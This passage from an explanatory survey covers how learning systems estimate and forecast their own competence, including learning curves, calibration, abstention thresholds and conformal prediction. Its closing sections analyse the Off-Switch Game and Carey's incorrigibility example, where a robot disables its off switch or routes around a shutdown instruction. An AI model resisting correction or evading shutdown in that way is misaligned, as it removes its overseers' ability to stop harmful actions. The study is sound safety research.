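On the fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods reached similar success rates, but the judgments made learning faster. Practising only the target gave a 0% success rate on all four targets. Most of the benefit came from knowing which goals help with others, and less came from the readiness scores.

These results understate how well learning progress works. Because only the target counted, the simpler method did not use progress on any other goal and practised them all equally often. When all 256 goals counted equally, learning progress beat both random practice and favouring goals of medium difficulty. In that setting, the language model's judgments gave the basic agent only a modest early advantage. They helped more when the agent could reuse learned skills as subroutines, raising average success from 25.5% to 31.3%.

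### Deciding when a learner is good enough

Learning progress can guide practice, but it doesn't show when a system is accurate enough to use. In *Beyond Cross-Validation*, Limberg, Wersing and Ritter (2020) studied this problem for classifiers that learn from a few new labels at a time. One of their examples is a robot mower that asks its owner which objects it may drive over.

Two standard methods estimate an image classifier's accuracy during training from the labels it has received. Cross-validation repeatedly trains the classifier on some of the labelled images and tests it on the rest. In an interleaved test, the classifier predicts each new image's label before learning from it, and the estimate is its average accuracy on, say, the last 30 images.

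Both methods are misleading when the classifier requests labels for the images it is least confident about, a common way to learn from fewer labels. Suppose 80% of images are easy, and the classifier gets 90% of the easy images and 50% of the hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is 82%, but if it requests labels only for hard images, an interleaved test will put its accuracy at 50%. Cross-validation also underestimates accuracy, because the images it holds out come from the same unusually hard collection. The interleaved test also relies on the last 30 answers, which came from earlier, usually worse, versions of the classifier. A random test set would avoid these errors but would require extra labels.

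Limberg and colleagues estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled images. Their method counts how many images fall into each range of confidence, and a regression model converts these counts into an estimate of accuracy. To train the regression model, the researchers train other copies of the same classifier on labelled data and record the counts and the true accuracy after every batch. The confidences don't need to be calibrated. If earlier copies with an average confidence of 0.9 were right only 70% of the time, the regression model can learn to correct for that.

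The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy during training. Each range covers four types of classifier, averaged over five datasets.

| Method | Labels for random images | Labels for the least certain images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.05–0.06 | 0.15–0.28 |
| Interleaved test | 0.06–0.07 | 0.24–0.28 |
| Confidence counts | 0.02–0.04 | 0.02–0.07 |

In a simulated robot task, training continued until the estimated accuracy reached 80%. The researchers then added five new kinds of object. The estimate fell after each addition, so training resumed. Apart from some fluctuations at the start, the estimate followed the true accuracy.

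The method assumes that confidence and accuracy are related in the same way on the new data as on the old. In a test with two artificial classes, moving one class across the other raised the error to as much as 0.35, but changing the number of examples made little difference. The classifiers were simple, such as nearest-neighbour methods, and most used features from networks that had already finished training. The regression model requires labels, so the method is most attractive to a manufacturer that can prepare one estimator for many robots.

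### Robots that have finished learning

Much work on robot self-assessment concerns systems that are no longer learning. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich studied robots whose decision-making algorithms were already complete, and trained only the assessors (*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, 2023). One assessor checks whether the designers' assumptions still hold, for example that the camera works properly, and predicts whether the robot will succeed. A second estimates whether that prediction is right, using information such as how much of the task the robot has completed.

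For a robot arm arranging blocks, the first assessor had an AUC of 0.774 and an expected calibration error of 24.4%, while the second had 0.948 and 2.6%. The first AUC measures how well the assessor separates successes from failures, and the second measures how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, so the higher AUC doesn't mean that the robot became better at predicting success.

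The US military research agency DARPA (2019) announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) program to develop learning systems that continuously assess their own performance. According to DARPA's *CAML* page, existing systems can't communicate "the completeness of their training relative to a given task". Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI to Tell You When It's Dumb* described the program as a four-year effort, and it is now complete.

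In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022), BAE Systems trained an image network to judge the distance to obstacles and, after training, predicted how reliable it would be in conditions such as rain, snow and dusk. Such predictions help a user decide when to rely on the network, but they don't affect what it learns.

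## Can present performance predict competence at the end of training?

A checkpoint's confidence can match its present accuracy without indicating how accurate it will be later. Suppose two checkpoints each answer 30% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, with an average confidence of 30%. One comes from a small model near the end of its run that will finish at 32%, and the other from a large model a tenth of the way through its run that will finish at 70%. To predict these final scores, a forecaster needs other information, such as how the scores have changed so far, how similar runs went, or what the rest of the training will contain.

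### Extending the curve

Most forecasts start from a learning curve, which plots a score against the amount of training. Learning-curve extrapolation assumes that the curve follows some family of formulas, finds the members of that family that fit the early scores, and calculates their later values. A common family is the power law:

score after t units of training = c − a × t^(−α)

Here c is the ceiling that the score approaches, a is the distance to the ceiling at t = 1, and α sets how fast that distance shrinks.

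A model might score 0.40 after 1 billion tokens, 0.60 after 4 billion and 0.70 after 16 billion. Each fourfold increase in training adds half as much as the one before, first 0.20 and then 0.10. Fitting the curve c − a × n^(−α) to these scores, where n is billions of tokens, gives α = 0.5, a = 0.40 and c = 0.80. If the run ends at 64 billion tokens, the forecast is 0.80 − 0.40 × 64^(−0.5) = 0.75.

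A little noise in the last score changes the forecast a good deal:

| Score at 16 billion tokens | Forecast at 64 billion | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Many curves fit a few noisy scores about equally well, so a good method gives a distribution over the final score instead of a single number.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives one reason why power laws are common. If a model removes a fixed share of its remaining error at each step, the error falls exponentially. Averaging many such curves with different rates can produce a power law. If the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape k and scale θ, the average remaining error at time t is (1 + θt)^(−k), which is close to a power law when t is large. A smooth curve can therefore come from many skills that a model learns at very different times,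 and a good forecast of the average may be of little use for predicting any one of them.

### A forecaster trained on simulated curves

In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network, LC-PFN, to make these forecasts. They generated 10 million artificial curves by mixing three formulas, one of them the power law above, and adding noise. The network learned to use the first part of a curve to estimate the probability that a later score would fall in each of 1,000 ranges. Training took about eight hours, and each forecast then took less than a tenth of a second. The best version of an older method, which searches through thousands of candidate curves for every new run, took more than 100 seconds.

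On simulated curves, LC-PFN gave the true later scores a higher probability than the older method did. On 20,000 real curves from four benchmarks, it did better than the older method with the same formulas on three benchmarks and about as well on the fourth.

The researchers also used LC-PFN to stop runs once their predicted chance of beating the best result so far fell to 5%. This found good models two to six times faster on 45 of 53 tasks. It failed on all three tasks from an image benchmark, as did simpler stopping rules, probably because the learning curves for those tasks bend in a way that none of the simulated ones did. Newer forecasters are designed to cover more curve shapes. *ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) added simulated runs that diverge. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) learns from real past curves and beat LC-PFN, especially when only a little of the curve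 was available.

Zhao and colleagues tested LC-PFN on recent language-model runs, using a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last observed value)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, and one no better than repeating the last value scores 0. From the first 20% of a run, LC-PFN's skill on pretraining loss was 0.66, so its error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value. On a smaller set of runs, its skill fell as it saw less of each run, from 0.48 with the first 20% to 0.18 with 10% and −1.13 with 5%, all measured against repeating the value at the 20% mark.

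### Plateaus and delayed generalization

A flat curve can mean that learning has finished or that a sharp improvement is still to come, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They trained a forecaster on simulated curves with flat starts, sudden changes of slope and temporary setbacks. But they did not train it to predict a new change of slope from a curve that was improving smoothly, because they considered such changes too hard to predict and expected that including them would make every forecast excessively uncertain.

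Grokking, or delayed generalization, is an extreme kind of plateau. In the standard example, a small network learns addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 gives 7, from only some of the possible sums. It soon gets every training sum right but does badly on the others. Thousands of epochs later, its accuracy on the other sums rises to nearly 100%. A power law fitted to the plateau would have predicted almost no improvement.

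Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that progress inside such a network began well before the jump in test accuracy. The finished network represented numbers as waves of a few frequencies and added them using trigonometry. When the researchers kept only those frequencies in earlier checkpoints, the loss was already falling while ordinary test accuracy was still poor. The general method had developed alongside the memorised answers, and test accuracy rose once training had removed most of those answers.

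Such a measure could help an engineer avoid stopping a run during a plateau. But Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the finished network to know which frequencies to keep, so their measure is better suited to explaining the jump than to forecasting it. Similarly, researchers identified the attention patterns that formed during the plateau in fact learning as progress by transplanting them from later checkpoints.

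### Information the output layer does not yet use

A model can also have information in its activations that its answers don't reflect. A language model's output layer holds a row of weights for every token, and a token's score depends on how well its row matches the model's final activations:

score of token v = activations · row for v

Early in training, both the activations and the output layer's rows are changing, so a wrong answer can come from either. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes in Pythia with prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are", not "is". At step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training, a probe on the 6.9-billion-weight model's activations could identify whether the subject was singular or plural almost every time, but the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance.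 Swapping in the output layer from other intermediate checkpoints didn't help. By the end of training, the model always chose correctly, though its answers at step 512 gave no reason to expect this.

The probe results should be compared with a baseline from before training. In another task, the model read that Lisa and Jane went to a store, Jane waited, and Lisa gave a ring to someone, and it had to name the recipient. A probe scored 0.928 on this task before the model had any training, because random weights preserve enough information about word order for a probe to work out the answer. The next table uses a simpler probe, and guessing would score about 50%.

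| Task | Probe before training | Probe at the end | Model's own answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural verb | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Name the recipient | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Name the larger number | 86% | 100% | 63% |
| Name the smaller number | 86% | 100% | 45% |

In the last two rows, a probe could recover the order of the two numbers perfectly from the finished model, but the model never learned to answer the questions reliably. A high probe score therefore shows that the model contains the information an ability would need, but it doesn't guarantee that the ability will develop.

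He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the output layer learned. After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with the fastest output layer had a validation loss 1.20 nats lower than the standard one. By the end of training, at 10 billion tokens, all the models' losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Someone choosing a training recipe from the early losses would have seen a large advantage that almost disappeared by the end. The mismatch is largest very early in training, so it matters less for a forecast made a fifth of the way through a run.

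### The rise when the learning rate falls

With a high learning rate, the weights keep moving around a good solution instead of settling into it. Engineers therefore usually lower the rate at the end of a run. This step, called decay or annealing, raises scores. Many language-model developers now hold the rate constant for most of the run and then lower it to zero or nearly zero.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, shows the effect at several points in one run. The developers kept the main run of an 8-billion-weight model at a constant learning rate and made side branches in which they lowered the rate. These branches ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and in each one scores rose quickly once the rate began to fall. Scores also rose quickly in the main run's second phase, when the rate began to fall after about 10 trillion tokens,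 with especially large gains on school arithmetic and step-by-step reasoning. A curve fitted to scores from before the rate fell would miss this rise.

Adding a fixed amount to the forecast wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that learning-rate decay lowered the loss more in larger models than in smaller ones with the same settings. Rankings made before decay can also mislead. The smallest learning rate in that study always looked best at that stage, possibly because higher rates add noise that later disappears. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) found a more stable ranking when runs differed in the length of the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. In a model with 100 million weights, decay mostly preserved the order of these runs, although it sometimes favoured longer warm-ups.

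### Averaging weights to estimate the annealed score

Developers can estimate the effect of decay without running it by averaging the weights of recent checkpoints. Unlike averaging scores, this produces a new model. Suppose M₁ to M₄ are four checkpoints, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the changes in weights between them. Then

(M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄) / 4 = M₁ + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃

Averaging checkpoints makes later changes count for less, much as a falling learning rate would. *WSM* (2025) develops this connection and converts various decay schedules into weights for the average. The match is only approximate, because a run with a falling learning rate would have passed through different parameter values.

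In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), a team at ByteDance averaged checkpoints saved while the learning rate was constant. Averaging raised the score on the HumanEval coding test from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion weights, and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion. The team then split the smaller model's run at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches for another 250 billion, lowering the learning rate in only one. The averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch at first did better than the branch with the lowered rate, and later did about as well.

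*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used checkpoint averaging to follow a much longer run. While the learning rate was constant, the best of three averages scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint across 12 benchmarks. The true advantage is probably slightly smaller, because the developers picked the best average each time. The gap mostly closed during the final 5 trillion tokens, as the learning rate fell. The developers estimate that averaging could replace test decays that use as much as 16% of pretraining compute.

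An averaged checkpoint estimates how good the model would be if learning-rate decay began at about that point, so an average at 10 trillion tokens does not predict the score at 25 trillion. It also doesn't account for later changes in the training data. In NVIDIA's run, the switch to higher-quality text came at 80% of training, just as the learning rate began to fall. Long decays are also harder to imitate. In experiments on a smaller model, averages beat real decay lasting about 500 billion tokens, but not decay lasting 1 trillion or more.

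### Small runs and early runs as evidence

Combining records of other runs with the start of the current one improves forecasts. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) used TabPFN, a network trained on artificial data tables, to predict the results of language-model training. Given benchmark scores from smaller models, it predicted the average accuracy of models with 750 million to 1 billion weights with a mean error of 1.62 percentage points, compared with 3.40 for a standard method, but it underestimated the strongest models. For seven larger runs, adding the first 20% of a run to the records cut the average error on the rest of the run by 56%, though not every forecast improved.

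Li and Liu also made a forecast during a large public training run. On 25 August 2026, when a Marin model with 535 billion weights was 3.84% of the way through training, they fixed a prediction of its loss based on four smaller runs and five early measurements. Over the next 14 measurements, their average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the project's own scaling law, which used only the smaller runs. All 14 measurements fell inside the forecast's 90% interval. These results are promising, but they don't test the forecast of the final loss, because the last measurement came at 14.61% of training. Li and Liu also settled the scoring rules after two of the results had arrived.

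Forecasts get worse for less regular curves. The table gives the skill of the forecasts Zhao and colleagues tested, all made from the first 20% of a run. The language models also received the run's settings, a description and some of its code.

| What the forecast predicted | Curve fitting | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuning loss | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly rewards | 0.13 | 0.43 |
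| Runs shared by the public, often with sparse records | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Showing GPT-5.6 Sol three related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%. None of the methods reliably predicted which runs would fail. Even when failure was only 2% of the run's length away, the best language models distinguished failing runs from healthy ones with an AUC of 0.73, while LC-PFN was near chance.

Descriptions of training were most useful when they revealed something that would happen later. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of small models and froze part of one model's weights after the first 20% of the run, so the early curves didn't reflect the change. Given a description of the freeze, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each picked the model with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever model was ahead at the 20% mark was right in 46% of pairs. A forecast of final competence therefore depends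 partly on the engineers' plans, which the checkpoint's weights can't contain.

### Could a model forecast its own competence?

None of these studies tested a model's forecasts of its own later competence. LC-PFN and TabPFN are separate programs from the models whose performance they predict, and the language models in Zhao and colleagues' tests predicted other systems' runs. Agents that follow learning progress come closer, because they favour goals on which they predict they will keep improving. However, their designers fixed the rule for making this prediction from past progress.

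The public Olmo 3 checkpoints would allow a direct test. At 40% of pretraining, the 7-billion-weight model got about 2,000 of Wang and colleagues' trivia questions wrong, and by the end it could answer 527 of them. Researchers could ask the 40% checkpoint for the probability that the finished model will get each of those 2,000 questions right, then check whether it gave higher probabilities to the 527 that the model went on to learn than to the rest.

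The forecast would have to come from an attached adapter. Researchers could train it on the checkpoint at 10% of training, with labels showing which questions the model had learned by 25%. The amount of training grows by a factor of 2.5 from 10% to 25%, as it does from 40% to the end. The test questions would have to be new to the adapter.

The checkpoint could score well just by knowing which facts are common, so its forecast would have to beat that of an unrelated model trained on the same labels. The forecast would also have to predict better than the checkpoint's current confidence does, since nearly correct answers may be the most likely to improve. To separate new knowledge from the effect of annealing, researchers could lower the learning rate in a copy of the 40% checkpoint and remove any questions whose answers this alone corrected. They could then repeat the test, giving the checkpoint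 a description of the remaining training data, to see how much of the error came from not knowing what was in it.

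## When should an unfinished system act, ask or abstain?

An engineer who deploys a partly trained model has to decide which tasks it may do alone. For the others, it can ask a person or abstain, leaving the task undone. The best choice depends on how likely the model is to succeed and on how bad it would be to make a mistake, interrupt someone with a question or leave the task undone.

### A threshold for acting

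Suppose an error costs 10, asking costs 1 and a correct action costs nothing. If the chance of success is p, acting has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p), which is less than 1 only when p is above 0.9. In general,

act if p > 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

If an error carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of c, a classifier should decline to classify an input whenever the most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less. The rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it in this form.

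How confident a system should be before it acts depends on its alternatives. Suppose a wrong action carries a penalty of 10, and p is the probability that the system is right. If nobody is available to ask and leaving the task undone carries a penalty of 3, the system should act whenever p is above 0.7. If it can ask someone who is always right, at a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.9. If that person is wrong 5% of the time, the average penalty for asking rises to 1.5 and the threshold falls to 0.85. Training that rewards only correct answers encourages guessing because it in effect sets the threshold at zero.

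The system has to apply the rule to its confidence, which may differ from its true chance of success.

| Confidence | True chance | Choice | Expected cost | Cost of the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Act | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | Act | 2 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | Ask | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Ask | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, an overconfident checkpoint acts with an expected loss of 2, when asking would have limited the loss to 1. In the last row, the confidence is even further off but does no harm, because the stated confidence and the actual accuracy are both below the threshold. A checkpoint with a modest expected calibration error (ECE) can therefore do more harm than one with a large ECE, if its calibration errors fall around 0.9.

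*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. An engineer would have to fit these thresholds to graded examples and probably refit them at the next checkpoint.

Often nobody can put a number on how bad an error is. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, study two approaches that don't need that number. One sets a maximum error rate for the answers the system gives and has it answer as many questions as possible. The other sets the share of questions it must answer and minimises the errors among them. They prove that in both cases the best strategy is to answer when the expected loss is below some threshold.

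When a fixed share of answers goes to reviewers, the system only needs to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. If reviewers can check 100 answers out of 1,000, the engineer sends them the 100 with the lowest confidence, whether or not the confidence is calibrated. If the engineer instead sets a confidence threshold based on costs, the confidence must also be calibrated near that threshold.

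### A learner that may not guess

Chow's rule takes the probability as given, but a learner's probabilities depend on what it has learned so far. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard, known as KWIK. The learner must either make a prediction accurate to within a chosen tolerance or reply "I don't know". After each "I don't know", it sees the right answer, possibly with noise. One inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit.

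A learner could meet this standard by never answering, so the framework also limits the number of "I don't know" replies. The guarantee holds for any questions in any order, even when the learner's own choices affect what it sees next, as they do for an agent that picks its own exercises.

Li and colleagues illustrate the need for this with an agent that repeatedly crosses a network by one of three paths. Each step has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It takes the middle path, which costs 13, and finds that setting all three weights to 1 matches every cost it has seen. With those weights the top path would cost 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle path and never discovers that the top one costs 12.

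A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from its observations. The agent has seen that a step with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1, so a step with [0, 1, 1] must cost 2. Its observations don't determine the cost of [0, 0, 1], which appears on the top path. If the agent provisionally treats unknown costs as zero, it tries the top path next and finds that this path has the lowest cost.

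### Running the enumeration algorithm

The simplest general KWIK algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses and assumes that one of them is true. If all the remaining hypotheses predict the same answer to a question, the learner gives that answer. If they disagree, it replies "I don't know", observes the right answer and deletes the hypotheses that were wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with n hypotheses gives this reply at most n − 1 times.

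One of the paper's examples is a bar where one guest starts fights and another always prevents them. With three guests, Ann, Ben and Cara, there are six possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. Suppose Ann is the troublemaker and Ben the peacemaker.

| Night | Guests | Predictions of the remaining pairs | Reply | Outcome | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 fight, 4 no fight | Don't know | Fight | 2 |
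| 2 | Ben, Cara | 2 no fight | No fight | No fight | 2 |
| 3 | Ann, Cara | 1 fight, 1 no fight | Don't know | Fight | 1 |
| 4 | Ann, Ben | 1 no fight | No fight | No fight | 1 |

On the second night the learner can answer although it hasn't identified the peacemaker, because both remaining pairs have Ann as the troublemaker and she isn't there. With 20 guests there are 380 pairs, so a learner that keeps the list outputs "I don't know" at most 379 times, whereas one that memorised the outcome for each group of guests might have to do so for all 1,048,576 groups.

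The learner's predictions are guaranteed to be accurate only if the truth is on its list. Suppose that Ben and Cara can both prevent fights, which none of the six pairs describes. The first two nights go as before, but on the third there is no fight, and the learner concludes that Cara is the only peacemaker. On the fourth night, Ann and Ben come without Cara, and the learner wrongly predicts a fight. It will repeat this mistake whenever those two come without Cara, because it observes the right answer only after saying "I don't know", and it never says that again. Li and colleagues note that the limit on the number of "I don't know" replies still holds when the truth is missing from the list, but the guarantee of accuracy doesn't.

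A longer list of hypotheses gives some protection. Li and colleagues describe a way to combine several KWIK learners, each with its own kind of hypothesis. In their example, one learner models the answer as the input's distance from an unknown point on a line, and another uses a straight-line formula. After training on an input of 2 with answer 2 and an input of 8 with answer 4, the first learner predicts 3 for an input of 1, and the second predicts 5/3. Because the predictions differ, the combined learner outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer of 3, and drops the straight-line learner. Combining learners in this way raises the upper bound on the number of "I don't know" outputs.

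Nobody can list all the hypotheses that a neural network might represent. An ensemble of networks is a rough substitute for that list, and the system can abstain when the members disagree. But the members can all make the same error, in which case there is no disagreement to detect.

Requiring every prediction to be correct can also make a system abstain very often. Suppose a machine has 40 switches and runs only when every switch in some unknown subset is on. A learner that may guess, and predicts "won't run" when in doubt, makes at most 41 mistakes. For n switches, the number of times a KWIK learner may need to say "I don't know" grows like 2^(n/2), which is around a million for 40 switches.

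Noise adds to the cost even in the simplest case, which is estimating the probability that a biased coin lands heads. To be within ε of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the learner needs

number of flips = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The formula gives 185 flips for estimating a coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 with 95% probability. An engineer would need the same number of graded attempts to estimate a checkpoint's success rate on one kind of task that precisely. The formula assumes a fixed probability, but a model's success rate can change while the engineer is still collecting the attempts.

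### Coverage without assumptions

Other, weaker guarantees hold whatever the truth is. In conformal prediction, a model outputs a set of possible answers that should contain the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. A system could act when the set contains a single answer and ask when it contains several. The standard method uses the model's errors on earlier graded examples to set the size of these sets. This works if the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning any order of them would be equally likely. Further training can break that condition, because the old errors come from a different version of the model.

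Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the condition and correct the size of the sets after every outcome. If α is the share of misses the engineer will accept, the method uses an adjustable level αₜ at step t and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the right answer was outside the set and 0 if it was inside, and γ is the step size, which the paper sets to 0.005. A lower αₜ produces larger sets. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

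The level can't drift far. Once it falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the next outcome can't be a miss and the level rises again. The opposite happens above 1, where the set is empty. Because the level stays within these limits, the misses must average out, and Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps

| share of misses − α | ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

If α₁ is also 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 steps the share of misses could be as high as 28%, but after 10,000 steps it must be between 8.2% and 11.8%. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the set sizes fluctuate more.

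Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock volatility, with a target of 90% coverage. Over rolling two-year windows, coverage stayed within chance variation of the target, while the method without updates failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose the four stocks they displayed because the method without updates failed on them, but the updating method also worked on the other eight they examined.

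The guarantee holds even if the model and its scores change at every step, which suits a system that is still learning. But the system must receive the right answer after every prediction, including those on which it acted alone. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the guarantee is also weaker than the standard one, because it applies only to the average over the whole stream. If five questions in six are easy, a system can reach 90% coverage by covering 98% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones. It could also reach 90% by listing every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answers the tenth time, which would give a user no useful information.

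### Calibrated on any sequence

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster's confidence can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent. The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random. Without randomness, the opponent could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

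Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who decides the weather. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could announce the known probability of rain each day, rounded to a fixed set of values. Because the game has a finite number of days and possible forecasts, the minimax theorem of game theory applies. It implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies, a single randomised strategy is good against all of them. The proof shows that N³ days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, or 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and a million for 1 point.

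A weather forecaster can become calibrated in the long run using only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, with no knowledge of weather, so long-run calibration is no evidence of competence. Similarly, a confidence estimator attached to a model could become calibrated on a stream of graded tasks without any information about which tasks the model can do.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score, which includes both calibration error and refinement error. They prove that forecasts can be calibrated without sacrificing refinement. Their simplest procedure replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If it rained on 40% of the earlier days with a forecast of 70%, the next forecast of 70% becomes 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration error, for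 any sequence of weather. An engineer could apply the procedure to a model's confidence during training, as long as graded outcomes keep arriving.

Better refinement can lower the total cost of acting and asking, even when calibration and accuracy stay the same. Take two checkpoints that are both perfectly calibrated and right on 80 of 100 tasks. One has a confidence of 0.8 on every task, so with the costs above it always asks, for a total cost of 100. The other has a confidence of 0.98 on half the tasks and 0.62 on the rest. It acts on the first half, where one expected error costs 10, and asks about the second half at a cost of 50, for a total of 60.

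### Correction as evidence

So far the system has decided when to involve a person, but a supervisor may also step in unasked and tell it to stop. The system then has to weigh that instruction against its own confidence. Suppose the supervisor stops 80% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an action was right, given a stop instruction, is

0.05p / (0.05p + 0.8(1 − p))

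After a disagreement, a confidence of 0.95 falls to 0.54, which is below the threshold of 0.9. The system should then stop, even though it is right in slightly more than half of these disagreements, because an error is ten times as bad as stopping. A confidence of 0.995 falls only to 0.93, so under the same rule the system should carry on. An overconfident system therefore discounts the corrections that would reveal its overconfidence.

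*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can also prevent the correction. It can act immediately without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either permits the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is valuable for the human, but it is uncertain how valuable the action is, while switching off is worth 0.

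Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is harmful. A perfectly rational human permits good actions and stops harmful ones. The last column is for a human who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| Robot's probability of harm | Act at once | Wait, rational human | Wait, fallible human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

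With a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is better whenever the robot considers both outcomes possible. The human's decision gives the robot information about the action, and if waiting does no harm itself, that information can't lower the expected value of the robot's decision. But the advantage of waiting shrinks from 4 to 0.2 to zero as the robot becomes more certain. With the fallible human, the robot expects to do better by waiting only if it puts the probability of harm above about 5%. A robot that puts the probability at 1% when it is really 20% will act at once and get an average of 4 instead of the 6.8 it would get by waiting.

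Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, whose errors are more common when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

incentive to wait = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of correction

Responsiveness is the average increase in the human's chance of permitting an action for each extra unit of the action's value. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's incentive to defer to the human grows with its uncertainty and disappears if the human's decisions are unrelated to the action's value. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't defer to the child. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

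In the basic game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The robot in this game is uncertain about the action's value, but its reasoning about that uncertainty is sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an off switch is needed most when that reasoning is faulty. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

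In his example, a risky plan is worth 2 in one situation and −50 in another, and the two are equally likely. A safe plan is always worth 1. The human knows which situation holds and gives the robot instructions. In 10% of cases, however, a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward formula, which then assigns the −50 outcome a value of +54. The faulty robot chooses the risky plan in either situation. It may correctly infer from the instructions that the plan would be disastrous, but under its formula that is a reason to go ahead.

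The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average value by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so on average the robot does more harm than good whatever the human says. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the human can first order the safe plan and then shut the robot down if it ignores that order. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

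Even this fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the shutdown instruction never applies, because a faulty robot will take that route. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, separately verified module that works despite large errors elsewhere, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it.

This failure resembles the one in the bar, where the learner was careful about the six pairs on its list but had no way to represent a second peacemaker. Carey's robot is uncertain about the situation but not about the formula it uses to evaluate it. In both cases, the error is in something the system's model doesn't treat as uncertain, so the system's confidence, whether high or low, doesn't reveal it.

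### Reasoning as if incomplete

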